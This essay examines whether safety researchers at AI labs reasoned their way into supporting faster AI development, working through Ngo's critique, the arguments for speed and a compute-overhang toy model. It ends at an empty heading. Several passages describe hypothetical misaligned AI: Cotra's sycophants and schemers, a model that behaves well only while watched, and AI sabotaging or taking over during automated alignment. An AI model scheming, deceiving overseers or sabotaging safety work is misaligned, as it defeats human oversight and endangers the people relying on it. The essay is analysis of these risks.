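# Motivated reasoning about the AI race among safety researchers at AI labs

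## What motivated reasoning is, and why it is alleged at AI labs

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants to reach influences how they think, usually without their noticing. In AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, critics apply the term to researchers who joined AI companies to make the technology safe and then came to accept arguments for building more powerful AI sooner. Richard Ngo, who worked at two of those companies, made the charge at length in *What just happened?* (2026). Some of the people closest to the events dispute how much of it is true.

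AI labs here are the companies that build the most capable AI models, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of their work goes into capabilities, or what an AI system can do. Alignment is the separate problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A safety researcher is someone whose stated reason for working on AI is to prevent serious harm from it. The definition has to rest on the stated reason because the work itself is hard to classify as safety or capabilities. For example, RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly) came largely from researchers who cared about alignment, but it also helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people wanted to use.

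Labs also compete through capability racing, which means speeding up the development of more capable AI to match or overtake rivals. An argument for speed is any argument that faster development, by one lab or by all of them, makes the outcome safer. Some people argue that a careful lab must stay at the front to have any influence, and others that safety research needs powerful models to study. A third argument is that progress now leaves less room for a sudden jump later by reducing compute overhang, the computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for AI. Any of these arguments could be right, but they are also very convenient for people whose employers sell capable AI, and that is the initial reason for suspecting motivated reasoning.

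### Why a safety researcher's opinion carries weight

Safety researchers have been scarce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) cited an estimate of 300 people doing full-time technical work on AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 or more in machine learning. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members at the time, in a company of about 400. These figures are old, but most of the disputed decisions were made around that time.

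Few outsiders can judge a lab's plans. A graduate with a job offer, a donor choosing between research groups or an official drafting a rule has to rely on someone who knows the models. A safety researcher at a lab seems ideal to ask, because they are both informed and worried about the risks. When a safety researcher says that going faster is fine, or even good, people give that more weight than the same claim from the lab's sales staff.

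Ngo gives the example of Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who joined OpenAI. Christiano had made good predictions about the course of AI, and Ngo says that people counted this in favor of OpenAI's whole strategy and that Christiano did not publicly correct them. In the comments under *What just happened?*, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls the answer that researchers were supposed to give when asked about existential risk. It dismissed the worry as science fiction and ended by pointing to the "team of expert researchers" building the AI, so the safety staff's presence could reassure people even if they said nothing.

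This testimony comes from a small community, and it is mixed. One commenter complained that people from labs get respect and invitations that equally able researchers outside never receive. Another, who organizes private retreats, replied that in their own circle a job at a lab badly hurts a person's reputation. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement. But if lab insiders' views have even a modest influence on recruits and officials, it matters what shapes those views.

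### Kunda's account

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. Both kinds of goal affect which memories, rules and evidence the person uses. A person with a directional goal searches memory for beliefs that support the conclusion they want, and may combine those beliefs into new theories that support it further. The search feels objective because the person does not see that a different goal would have led them to different material.

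Accuracy goals help, within limits. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. But in experiments that varied the timing, expecting this helped only if it began before people saw the evidence. On some tasks, the extra effort made judgments worse because the method people thought best was faulty.

For the labs, the most important part of Kunda's account is the limit it sets on wishful belief. Kunda argued that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence for it. In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to believe that extraversion was beneficial and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion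 was beneficial, but the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. In a classic 1959 study, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as very enjoyable came to see it more favorably, but much less favorably than they had described it. Their ratings rose from about −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5.

The theory predicts that a researcher who fears AI and takes a job at a lab will shift their views modestly, in directions they can find reasons for, not that they will decide within a month that AI is harmless. Jan Kulveit, of a Prague research group that studies alignment, describes this kind of shift in a comment under *What just happened?*. In Kulveit's experience, people seldom decide to do harm for money. Instead, their beliefs change until the rewarding action seems acceptable, or even helpful. Someone who makes a choice first and finds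 the reasons for it afterward is rationalizing.

If people can believe only what they can find reasons for, they have the most room to believe what they want when a question is vague. Kunda cites direct evidence that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that can mean many things, such as sensitivity, than on traits with a plain meaning, and that this tendency shrinks when an experimenter gives them a specific definition. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still use Kunda's distinction between the two goals and also report that the bias seems most prevalent where information is ambiguous. They add that reality limits the bias too, since there is little point in believing oneself a gifted athlete if the next competition will show otherwise.

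A researcher who believes that a product launch made the world safer is unlikely to see that belief tested. Checking it would require knowing what would have happened if the lab had held back, such as whether a rival would have launched the same thing three months or three years later, and whether governments would have paid attention earlier or later. Many answers are plausible, and nobody can rerun the decade to see which is true. By contrast, the same researcher can find out within days whether a new training method raises a model's score on a test. One would expect wishes to distort beliefs about the launch far more than beliefs about the training method.

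Expertise does not clearly protect against motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a study in which clinical psychologists, reasoning about diagnoses, favored information that fit what they already thought. They found mixed evidence on whether skilled reasoners are less prone to this bias in general. Some studies link scientific reasoning ability to less bias, while in others people used that ability to defend their initial views.

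### Sycophancy as a human trait

People can reason badly because they want a conclusion to be true, or because they don't want to fall out with someone who believes it. The vocabulary for the second motive comes from an essay about AI, Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they get the job. The child can judge the candidates only by their behavior, and all three types can behave alike during the interview.

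In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for people training an AI model, and the candidates for the models that training might produce. For instance, a sycophantic model that gives financial advice might steer customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look very good and the customers approve.

Ngo applies the division to people, and treats it as a spectrum from full scheming to full sincerity rather than three separate categories. He describes sycophancy in a person as a habit of flinching away from criticizing powerful people, contradicting them, and even privately thinking badly of them. Unlike an ordinary flatterer, who knows the boss is wrong, a sycophant in Ngo's sense never quite forms the thought.

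Some of Ngo's examples are of his own motivated reasoning. One concerns arguments that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in person. A smaller one concerns a post by Adam Shimi, one of the very few people in the alignment community who wrote before ChatGPT about the community's reluctance to criticize the labs. While preparing *What just happened?*, Ngo came across the post again and found that he had given it the strongest downvote the site allowed. He thinks he did it because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI.

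Sycophancy is easy to confuse with deference, which means adopting a view because somebody else holds it. Deference can be reasonable, since nobody has time to check everything. A new employee who trusts a colleague's judgment about hardware, for example, is probably right to. Deference goes wrong when the employee defers because of the other person's power over their career rather than that person's track record.

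### Ngo's thesis

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and moved to OpenAI in 2021; AXRP's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022) describes him as a former research engineer at DeepMind. He argues that two habits, which might have been harmless apart, did great damage together. Safety researchers justified their work by its marginal impact, the difference it would make given what everyone else was doing, and such arguments are so flexible that a person can find one for nearly anything. These researchers were also very reluctant to criticize powerful people, so nobody spoke up when someone misused such an argument. Ngo calls the combination "pragmatic alignment" and argues that it allowed researchers at all three labs to drive capabilities forward while believing, or at least saying, that they were helping safety.

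Ngo says he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want should not have great power, and that neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, since that would take the same large-scale guessing about consequences that he distrusts in others. He also does not think safety researchers are worse than other people. He accuses them because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of their size, whereas he expects nearly all capabilities researchers simply to follow local incentives.

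Several readers pointed out that Ngo has incentives too. One noted that his contrarian posts have won him plenty of approval and probably more respect than he had at OpenAI. Ngo himself says that he argues for integrity with money and prestige he got from OpenAI, and that this should make readers more skeptical of him. It should, a little, but his recollections still have value, particularly the ones that embarrass him.

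### The rival explanation

One of the longer replies to *What just happened?* suggests that the researchers may simply have disagreed with Ngo. The commenter argues that alignment is poorly understood, and that in such fields people who start from different assumptions end up far apart without anyone being biased. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the work of aligning later ones will think that more capable AI brings the solution closer along with the danger. Speeding it up will then seem less harmful to them than to someone who expects humans to do the work. Someone who cares less about whether humanity survives than about how good the future is if it does might also sincerely accept some acceleration. On this view, the researchers' actions can be explained without appealing to pay or flattery.

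Sam Marks leads the team at Anthropic that works on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check themselves. He agrees with Ngo that alignment work often made AI more valuable commercially and so sped up its development, and when he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have made the same ones. But he doesn't think this settles the matter. In his view, progress on alignment was bound to make better products, and the benefits might still outweigh the harm. He calls this his crux, meaning that he would rethink his career if he were shown that the work made things worse on balance.

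A commenter who had worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI took a position between the two. They wrote that the essay captured much of what had happened but did not describe their own reasoning, and that they had argued at the time against several of the justifications Ngo attacks. So the pressure did not sway everyone, which fits either explanation. Both explanations can also be true of the same person. Hutmacher and colleagues think biased judgments generally come from a combination of wishes and prior beliefs, which are hard to separate because people so often want their existing beliefs to be true.

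### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the quarrel comes from running three questions together:

- Is the argument sound?
- Why does this person believe it?
- How much should their believing it move anyone else?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A researcher might accept a good argument for speed because it came with a good salary, or give up a fortune for a bad one. Whether an argument is sound depends on its premises and steps, which anyone can examine without knowing who is speaking. Under *What just happened?*, for example, someone suggested that greater capability may be the most likely path to safety, since nobody can uninvent the technology. The reply was that such reasoning credits one's work with its good effects but treats the bad effects as things that would have happened anyway. Whether or not that objection succeeds, it concerns how the argument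 counts effects, and it would apply equally if the speaker had nothing to gain.

An insider's motives matter when outsiders cannot check the reasoning and have only the insider's word. An endorsement is evidence to the extent that the person would have said something different if the facts had been different. If a researcher would have approved of the lab's pace whatever the facts, the approval is not evidence about the pace. This is true even if the researcher is sincere and the lab is right.

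In much of their exchange, Marks and Ngo addressed different questions from this list. Marks asked whether alignment work had done more harm than good, and wanted a careful account of the benefits. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals such an account would need. He asked instead whether people had reached their conclusions through reasoning that incentives easily corrupt. Even a full answer to that question would not provide the account Marks wanted.

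## Stating the argument for speed so that it can be tested

Arguments for speed usually circulate as slogans, which are hard to check. A typical one, from OpenAI's charter, is that to have a good effect on society, "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." Readers can agree or disagree with this without knowing what would make it false. To test it, someone has to write down what it assumes, what would happen if OpenAI were not on the cutting edge, and what observation would count against it.

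Written out, the claim that a lab needs to be at the frontier comes to something like this:

1. Labs with the most capable models have a large say in how safely AI develops, and a lab that falls behind loses its say.
2. Advocacy and policy work cannot replace that influence.
3. This lab would use the influence better than whichever lab took its place.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm of making the race faster.

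A specific counterfactual, such as "If we stayed a year behind, lab X would lead, test its models less and ignore our advice," makes the argument testable. If the lab reaches the front and then releases models on the same schedule as its rivals, with the same precautions, the third premise is probably false. If outside evaluators get labs to change their practices without building models themselves, the second is doubtful. If rivals respond to the lab's progress by doubling their spending, the fourth needs to be reconsidered.

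People at the labs have relied on five more specific arguments, and each can go through the same treatment.

### Safety research needs the strongest models

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Ngo quotes this in *What just happened?* and also quotes Geoffrey Irving, then Amodei's colleague. Irving recalls that when the team's models did not follow instructions, the team decided, "let's just make the language models stronger."

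The argument clearly has some merit, since nobody could have studied how chatbots flatter their users before there were chatbots. But it justifies speed only if the important failures don't appear until models are stronger than the existing ones, and if studying those failures early is worth having the models early. The alternative is to do the same research on the same models a year or two later.

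Some evidence that small models are good enough for safety research counts against the argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models that anyone can download. These models had roughly two to seven billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

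The reply is in the same paper. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new in frontier models or were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues experimented on small models, but a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, invented the methods.

A commenter under *What just happened?* made a more basic objection. If strong models arrive sooner, research on them starts sooner, but so does the danger, and the time between the two is no longer than before. Another commenter answered that this holds only if the world would stop once the danger became clear. A problem can be clear enough for a company to work on well before anyone would pause for it. The two therefore disagree about how governments and companies would react to a warning, which has little to do with how research works.

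### Someone else will build it anyway

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes a careful version of this argument from Google DeepMind's safety framework. The framework says that if other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." The premises are that others will have an equivalent system at about the same time, and that they would not wait if this lab waited. To make these premises testable, the lab has to name the other builder and say when it would have its system.

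Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by arguing that someone else would go ahead anyway, though he does not remember clearly. He objects that safety researchers were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that labs developed in 2022, so the "someone else" was often another safety researcher acting on the same argument.

Suppose labs A, B and C can each launch a chatbot in 2022, and the next company able to do it would get there in 2025. If A held back, B and C would still launch in 2022, so A's staff count their lab's effect on the date as zero. B and C reason the same way. The three estimates add up to zero, even though the chatbot would arrive three years later if all three labs held back. Splitting the three years equally would attribute one year to each lab.

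If Lab A really cannot influence B and C, it is right about its own effect. But it would be wrong to conclude that the three labs together did no harm, or to overlook the possibility of agreeing to wait. Safety researchers at the three real labs were in a better position to agree than most competitors, since many knew each other and shared the same worries. Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure."

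The size of the joint effect depends on how far behind the fourth company is. If it had been two months behind instead of three years, the labs would have been nearly right. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* has the best reply to Ngo on this point, which is that plenty of capable builders had no particular commitment to safety. On an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later a model from Elon Musk's xAI matched OpenAI's o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its success between those two dates.

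But those figures come from after ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field, so we can't infer from them how far behind Meta would have been without ChatGPT. One commenter who rejects most of Ngo's account estimated that the safety community sped up AI by at most two to four years in total. That is a guess, but it leaves room for a large effect.

### A careful lab should lead

This argument is about who should lead, on the assumption that somebody will. It holds only if the careful lab would behave differently when it matters, and if the benefit of its care outweighs the harm from its progress speeding up everyone else. The version about China assumes that a Chinese project would otherwise get there first, and that the outcome would then be worse.

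Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness* that the United States should lead in AI. One section is headed "Why The Project is the only way," where "The Project" refers to a government-led effort to build advanced AI.

The strongest objection is that racing helps create the rival it is meant to beat. Ngo makes this point about Amodei, whose early work at OpenAI helped set off the race that Anthropic now says it must win. Ngo compares this race to the years before the First World War, when each country's reasons for arming could look sensible to that country but the combined result was a catastrophe.

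Defenders reply that restraint by one side has a poor record. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the largest bomb test in history and the Cuban missile crisis before they signed a test-ban treaty in 1963. It also argues that Anthropic's attempt to set an example led to weaker rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had no such effect at xAI. This second point also counts against the defenders, because a careful leader achieves less than they claim if the least careful lab ignores its example.

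People who argue for speed usually don't say what observation would prove them wrong. *A frontier AI company should shut down* is addressed to people who think a safety-minded lab should close under some circumstances but not yet, and it asks them, "Under what conditions should they shut down?" OpenAI's charter gave a partial but specific answer. The company would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was closer to building human-level AI, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to count.

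### Being inside gives influence

One of Ngo's critics wrote in the comments that "AI will be built by people who build AI," so those people had better care about the risks. The critic argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away, other companies would have carried on, and nobody in charge would have been listening by the time things became critical. This supports speed only if influence requires helping with capabilities. Another commenter made that claim, saying that even a lab that refused to race commercially would need "frontier capability parity" to have any effect on safety.

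The most telling objection comes from inside Anthropic. Marks calls the idea of joining a lab to gain political leverage over it "currently weak." He expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He also thinks Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments anyway, and that the company already has so many staff who care about safety that one more makes little difference. (He is much more positive about doing safety research there, which is a separate reason for joining.)

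People outside the labs also have influence, and the counterfactual has to include that influence. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) criticizes the default strategy of "marginal improvement from within" and urges researchers to speak openly. In *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a discussion of one researcher's departure, a participant thought that leaving publicly had probably done more good than making the same points to coworkers would have.

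There is at least one documented case of people changing a lab's policy from the inside. The former DeepMind communications employee who described the scripted answer about science fiction also says that months of internal advocacy got the rules relaxed, after which the safety team could publish more. This is the right kind of evidence because it includes a specific decision and who changed it, but the decision was about what researchers could say. To support an argument for speed, someone would have to name a decision about building or releasing models that safety staff changed, and show that they could not have changed it at a lab that was further behind.

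### More capable AI will do the alignment research

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has for years advocated getting AI to do alignment research. Marks set out the plan in steps in his exchange with Ngo, describing it as "iterative safe development of successive AI systems." Call the systems AI-1, AI-2 and so on. For every system AI-N, two things must be true:

1. AI-N does not successfully take over.
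2. AI-N is useful enough to help people make sure that both conditions hold for AI-(N+1). It must be capable of the work, and it must not sabotage it.

The argument has the structure of a proof by induction, in which each case secures the next, so one bad handover can break it. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of going well, independently of the others, ten in a row would all go well only about 60 percent of the time.

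Marks offers the plan as a reason to value small improvements in each model's safety, not as a reason to hurry. An argument for speed also requires the premise that AI gets better at alignment research at least as fast as it gets more dangerous. Two studies from August 2026 provide conflicting evidence on that premise.

Chen and colleagues ran five automated researchers in parallel on each of their ten failures. Each one proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior the method closed. The automated researchers had to write up each method before seeing its result, so they could not make up a rationale afterward. On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another test the automated researchers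 never saw.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat theirs on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the AI, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the humans were paid $150 an hour.

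In the experiment closest to Marks's plan, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

All of this work had a score to aim at. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill that has no such score, telling a good research proposal from a poor one. Experienced safety researchers rated AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test kept only judgments that the researchers made with strong confidence and in which the ratings differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher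 would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the leaders at general computer work.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the best model had used very little reasoning. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study of more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas, found a similar weakness. In blind comparisons with human papers, experts rated AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected chance of success.

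Work that looks better than it is would be a serious problem for the plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if no AI ever tries to sabotage it. (One of them is Irving, who is now at the UK's AI Security Institute.) Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. There is a hint of this in Chen and colleagues' results, where 98 percent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that in this case people may discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

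Ngo's objection to Marks is similar. Ngo says there is no "solid feedback signal" for how close an AI is to taking over, so a lab can go on believing the plan is working until it fails. He suggests a different condition, that no AI system should gain more power for itself than humans gain by deploying it, but admits this would be hard to measure.

Marks mentions two things that can be observed: today's models mostly refrain from the harm they could do, and they reason in text that people can read. A change in either would be a warning, though neither would reveal a model that had learned to behave well while people were watching. A more practical test of the argument for speed is to compare how much the same AI helps alignment research and capabilities research. Ngo expects it to help capabilities research more, and Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment could fall behind, because feedback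 on capabilities is easier to get.

### Signs of an argument too loose to test

In several of these arguments, the counterfactual was the hardest part to fill in. Ngo complains that people often appear to compare two possible worlds without describing the second one. A lab may say that its launch was good for safety without saying who would have launched instead, or when. One of his critics replied that such comparisons are hard for everybody, and that attempting them with some rationalization mixed in is better than giving them up. That is a reasonable defense of rough estimates, but someone who has not said what they are comparing the launch with has not made an estimate.

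Another sign is a double standard that treats the harms of a lab's work as inevitable but not the benefits. Suppose a lab trains a powerful model and uses it to write a good safety paper. If the lab says that a rival would have trained the same model within six months, it should also ask whether the rival's safety team would have written much the same paper. A commenter under *What just happened?* called this double standard "accounting fraud." The person accused replied that counterfactual accounting "cuts both ways," which is true, and is the reason to apply it to the benefits too.

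The last sign is that the supposed bottleneck keeps moving. People often defend speeding up one ingredient of AI progress by saying that another ingredient sets the pace, so no harm is done. The compute overhang argument is the best-known example of this defense. Then somebody speeds up the other ingredient and defends it the same way. Ngo calls this the "bottleneck of the gaps," because the limit on progress always turns out to be whatever safety-minded people have not yet started working on. He mentions some who worked on getting US visas for AI researchers and others who were considering a Europe-wide AI project. Any one of these people could have been right about what was holding AI back. Checking this would require them to name the bottleneck before starting work and to say what they would do if it disappeared.

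## A worked test: the compute overhang argument

The compute overhang argument is the easiest argument for speed to put into numbers, because it is about how fast progress happens and when. Chips improve and multiply whether or not AI labs use them. If labs hold back for some years and then start, they can move from a worrying system to a dangerous one just by buying the computing power that has gone unused. If they start early and use everything available, each further step has to wait for new chips. Building sooner therefore brings the danger closer, but it also slows progress near the dangerous level, when extra time is most useful.

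The overhang argument is about how fast AI improves at a given level of capability, not on a given date. Ngo objects that things take time, so work done earlier lets people do more later. A commenter under *What just happened?* replied that this was true but irrelevant, since everyone agreed that work now would bring powerful AI sooner. The claim was that AI, once powerful, would then improve more slowly because fewer chips would exist.

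### Altman's and Christiano's versions

Altman made the argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The post defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff, the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors, is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon and a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" more likely. He wrote nothing else about the overhang and gave no figures.

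Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that if AGI came very soon, labs could still buy much more compute, so the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader replied that this confused two kinds of ten-year timeline. In one, people work on AGI throughout and it takes ten years. In the other, they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. A large stock of idle compute builds up only in the second, so the argument supports using chips as they arrive, which isn't the same as wanting AGI early.

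In another passage of Altman's post, OpenAI suggests that leading labs may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. This is in some tension with the argument, because such a limit would create an overhang if chip production continued.

Christiano used the argument more than once. In a defense of RLHF that *What just happened?* quotes, he wrote that avoiding the technique would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. He also preferred a world where training a transformative AI cost $10 billion to one where it cost $1 billion, because it is much harder to multiply spending by ten when it is already enormous.

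Christiano's fullest version of the argument is in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He was encouraging ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to publish more about language model agents, programs that let a model take a series of steps toward a goal. The worry was that this would speed up progress on agents. He replied that agents had received so little investment that many easy improvements remained, like "dry tinder," and that later investment would bring them all at once. He thought the same was true, to a lesser extent, of most AI spending in 2023. If labs bought every available chip, they could train bigger models the next year, but the next boost would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

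Unlike Altman, Christiano gave numbers. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow it down by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more, since researchers could study real failures and governments tend to react to what AI can already do. He found it implausible that the useful policy work comes from a few altruists who would do it anyway, because the amount and quality of policy research had grown as AI improved.

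Speeding up is worthwhile if the number of days given back per day lost, multiplied by the worth of a later day relative to an earlier one, is more than one. Christiano guessed 0.5 days given back and a relative worth of 2, which gives exactly 0.5 × 2 = 1, and he called the sign of the net effect ambiguous. For the gain to match the loss, later days need to be worth about 1.1 times as much as earlier ones if 0.9 days are given back per day lost, and ten times as much if only 0.1 are.

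A footnote limits the argument. If people sped up everything by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day earlier and nobody would get any time back. The average time regained across all kinds of progress is therefore zero, so if speeding up a neglected input gains time, speeding up some other input must lose it. Christiano thought the figure was probably above zero for software and "well below 0" for more or better chips. The argument therefore can't justify speeding up everything at once, and it counts against making more chips, which Altman later sought to do, as *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out.

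### A toy model

The numbers here are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose AI at a "warning level" is capable enough to alarm researchers and governments, and a "dangerous level" takes 30 times as much effective compute. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

If labs already use all the compute available, and it grows 2.5 times a year, the gap between the two levels lasts

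ln 30 / ln 2.5 = 3.7 years.

If labs start late, suppose they reach the warning level with a hundred times more compute available than they are using, and that they absorb this overhang at a steady rate over 18 months, on top of the usual growth. The gap then lasts

ln 30 / (ln 2.5 + ln 100 / 1.5) = 0.85 years,

or about 10 months. Starting early has made the gap 2.9 years longer.

Suppose also that starting late delays the warning level by 4 years. Starting early then loses 4 years before the warning level and gains 2.9 years between it and the dangerous level, so the dangerous level arrives about 14 months sooner. Starting early is better only if a month between the two levels is worth more than about 1.4 months before the warning. Christiano guesses that later time is worth double, which would make starting early the better choice.

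Changing one assumption reverses the result. If early success attracts enough investment that compute grows by a factor of 5 each year instead of 2.5, the gap shrinks to 2.1 years and the early start gains only about 15 months. The break-even rises to about 3.2, so starting early loses under the same guess about the value of time.

Other changes also affect the result. The last column shows how many earlier months one month in the gap must be worth for an early start to be a net benefit.

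| What changes | Gap after an early start | Gap after a late start | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 years | 10 months | 1.4 |
| Early success raises growth to 5 times a year | 2.1 years | 10 months | 3.2 |
| Growth is 5 times a year either way | 2.1 years | 9 months | 2.9 |
| The overhang is fourfold | 3.7 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 |
| Better algorithms multiply growth by a further 3.5 either way | 1.6 years | 8 months | 4.4 |
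| Late starters never catch up | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | Never pays |

### Whether late starters would catch up

The bottom row matters most because the overhang argument depends on the lab catching up after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple pictures of a lab that pauses its larger training runs. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab jumps back to that curve after the pause. In the other, the lab resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause sets it back two years. The author expects the truth to lie somewhere between them but doesn't know where.

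The argument has little historical support. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none. AI could still be an exception, since a lab with money can rent more chips and run much the same training program on a larger scale, but a fast catch-up would have no clear precedent.

The size of the overhang is also doubtful. Four years of growth at 2.5 times a year would produce only a 39-fold overhang in compute, so the toy model's hundredfold figure requires something else to have accumulated too, such as better algorithms that nobody had applied. Using the smaller figure makes little difference, because a 39-fold overhang puts the break-even at 1.5.

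Whether the chips would have existed at all matters more. Much of the growth in compute happened because AI was succeeding and people ordered chips for it. Without that demand, labs would have come back to whatever chips the rest of the computer industry had produced. A commenter under *What just happened?* who used to find the overhang argument "extremely convincing" now doubts it for roughly this reason. They wrote that if the boom in language models had come four years later, four more years of Moore's law would not have made it go much faster. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so four years would produce the fourfold overhang in the table, where the break-even is 2.6.

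### Whether early success brings more chips

Ngo's main evidence against the argument is that investment rose in response to AI progress. He cites figures indicating that AI investment made up 39 percent of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that capital spending by just five technology companies has overtaken the world's investment in oil and gas production. He thinks this is a bad sign for the argument if hardware was supposed to be the input that nobody could speed up.

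The most persistent defender of the argument in the comments conceded part of this. They wrote that the argument could be undermined if impressive AI leads people to invest more in hardware, though this depends on the timing and they had not worked through the details. Another commenter replied that chip factories are already at capacity, so more money would not bring more chips sooner. If so, growth would stay nearer to 2.5 than to 5. But investors are also spending money to ease the bottlenecks. Ngo mentions that Situational Awareness, an investment fund with the same name as Aschenbrenner's memo, put $400 million into one of them.

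Recent growth figures are mostly higher than the toy model's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) discusses a scenario in which total compute rises about a hundredfold between roughly 2030 and 2033, or 4.6-fold a year, counting only hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year. If algorithms kept improving that fast while hardware grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow almost ninefold a year. Even labs that had used every chip from the start would then cross the gap in 19 months, and each month in the gap would have to be worth more than four earlier months.

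The same paper also gives the defenders some support. Their argument requires compute to determine how fast AI progresses, and in the paper's model it does. The paper combines this model with OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. Allowing for slower growth in compute moves the projected arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. The authors call this scenario primarily illustrative.

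Another commenter defended the argument by saying that the hardware boom would have come whenever the race began, and that a later start would have made it steeper. This helps the argument only slightly in the toy model, where giving late starters the same fivefold growth lowers the break-even from 3.2 to 2.9, because they already cross most of the gap by absorbing the overhang.

### Takeoff driven by software

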